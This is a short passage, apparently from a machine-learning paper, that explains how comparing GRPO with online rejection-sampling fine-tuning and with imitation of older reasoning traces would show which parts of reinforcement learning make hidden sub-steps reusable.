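The comparison between methods instead tests which parts of GRPO are needed. If online RFT matches GRPO, the model's own attempts and a check of the answer are enough, and learning from failures adds little. If imitating the older traces also matches GRPO, fresh attempts are unnecessary too. The comparison would show that reinforcement learning itself makes hidden sub-steps easier to reuse only if GRPO outperformed both.
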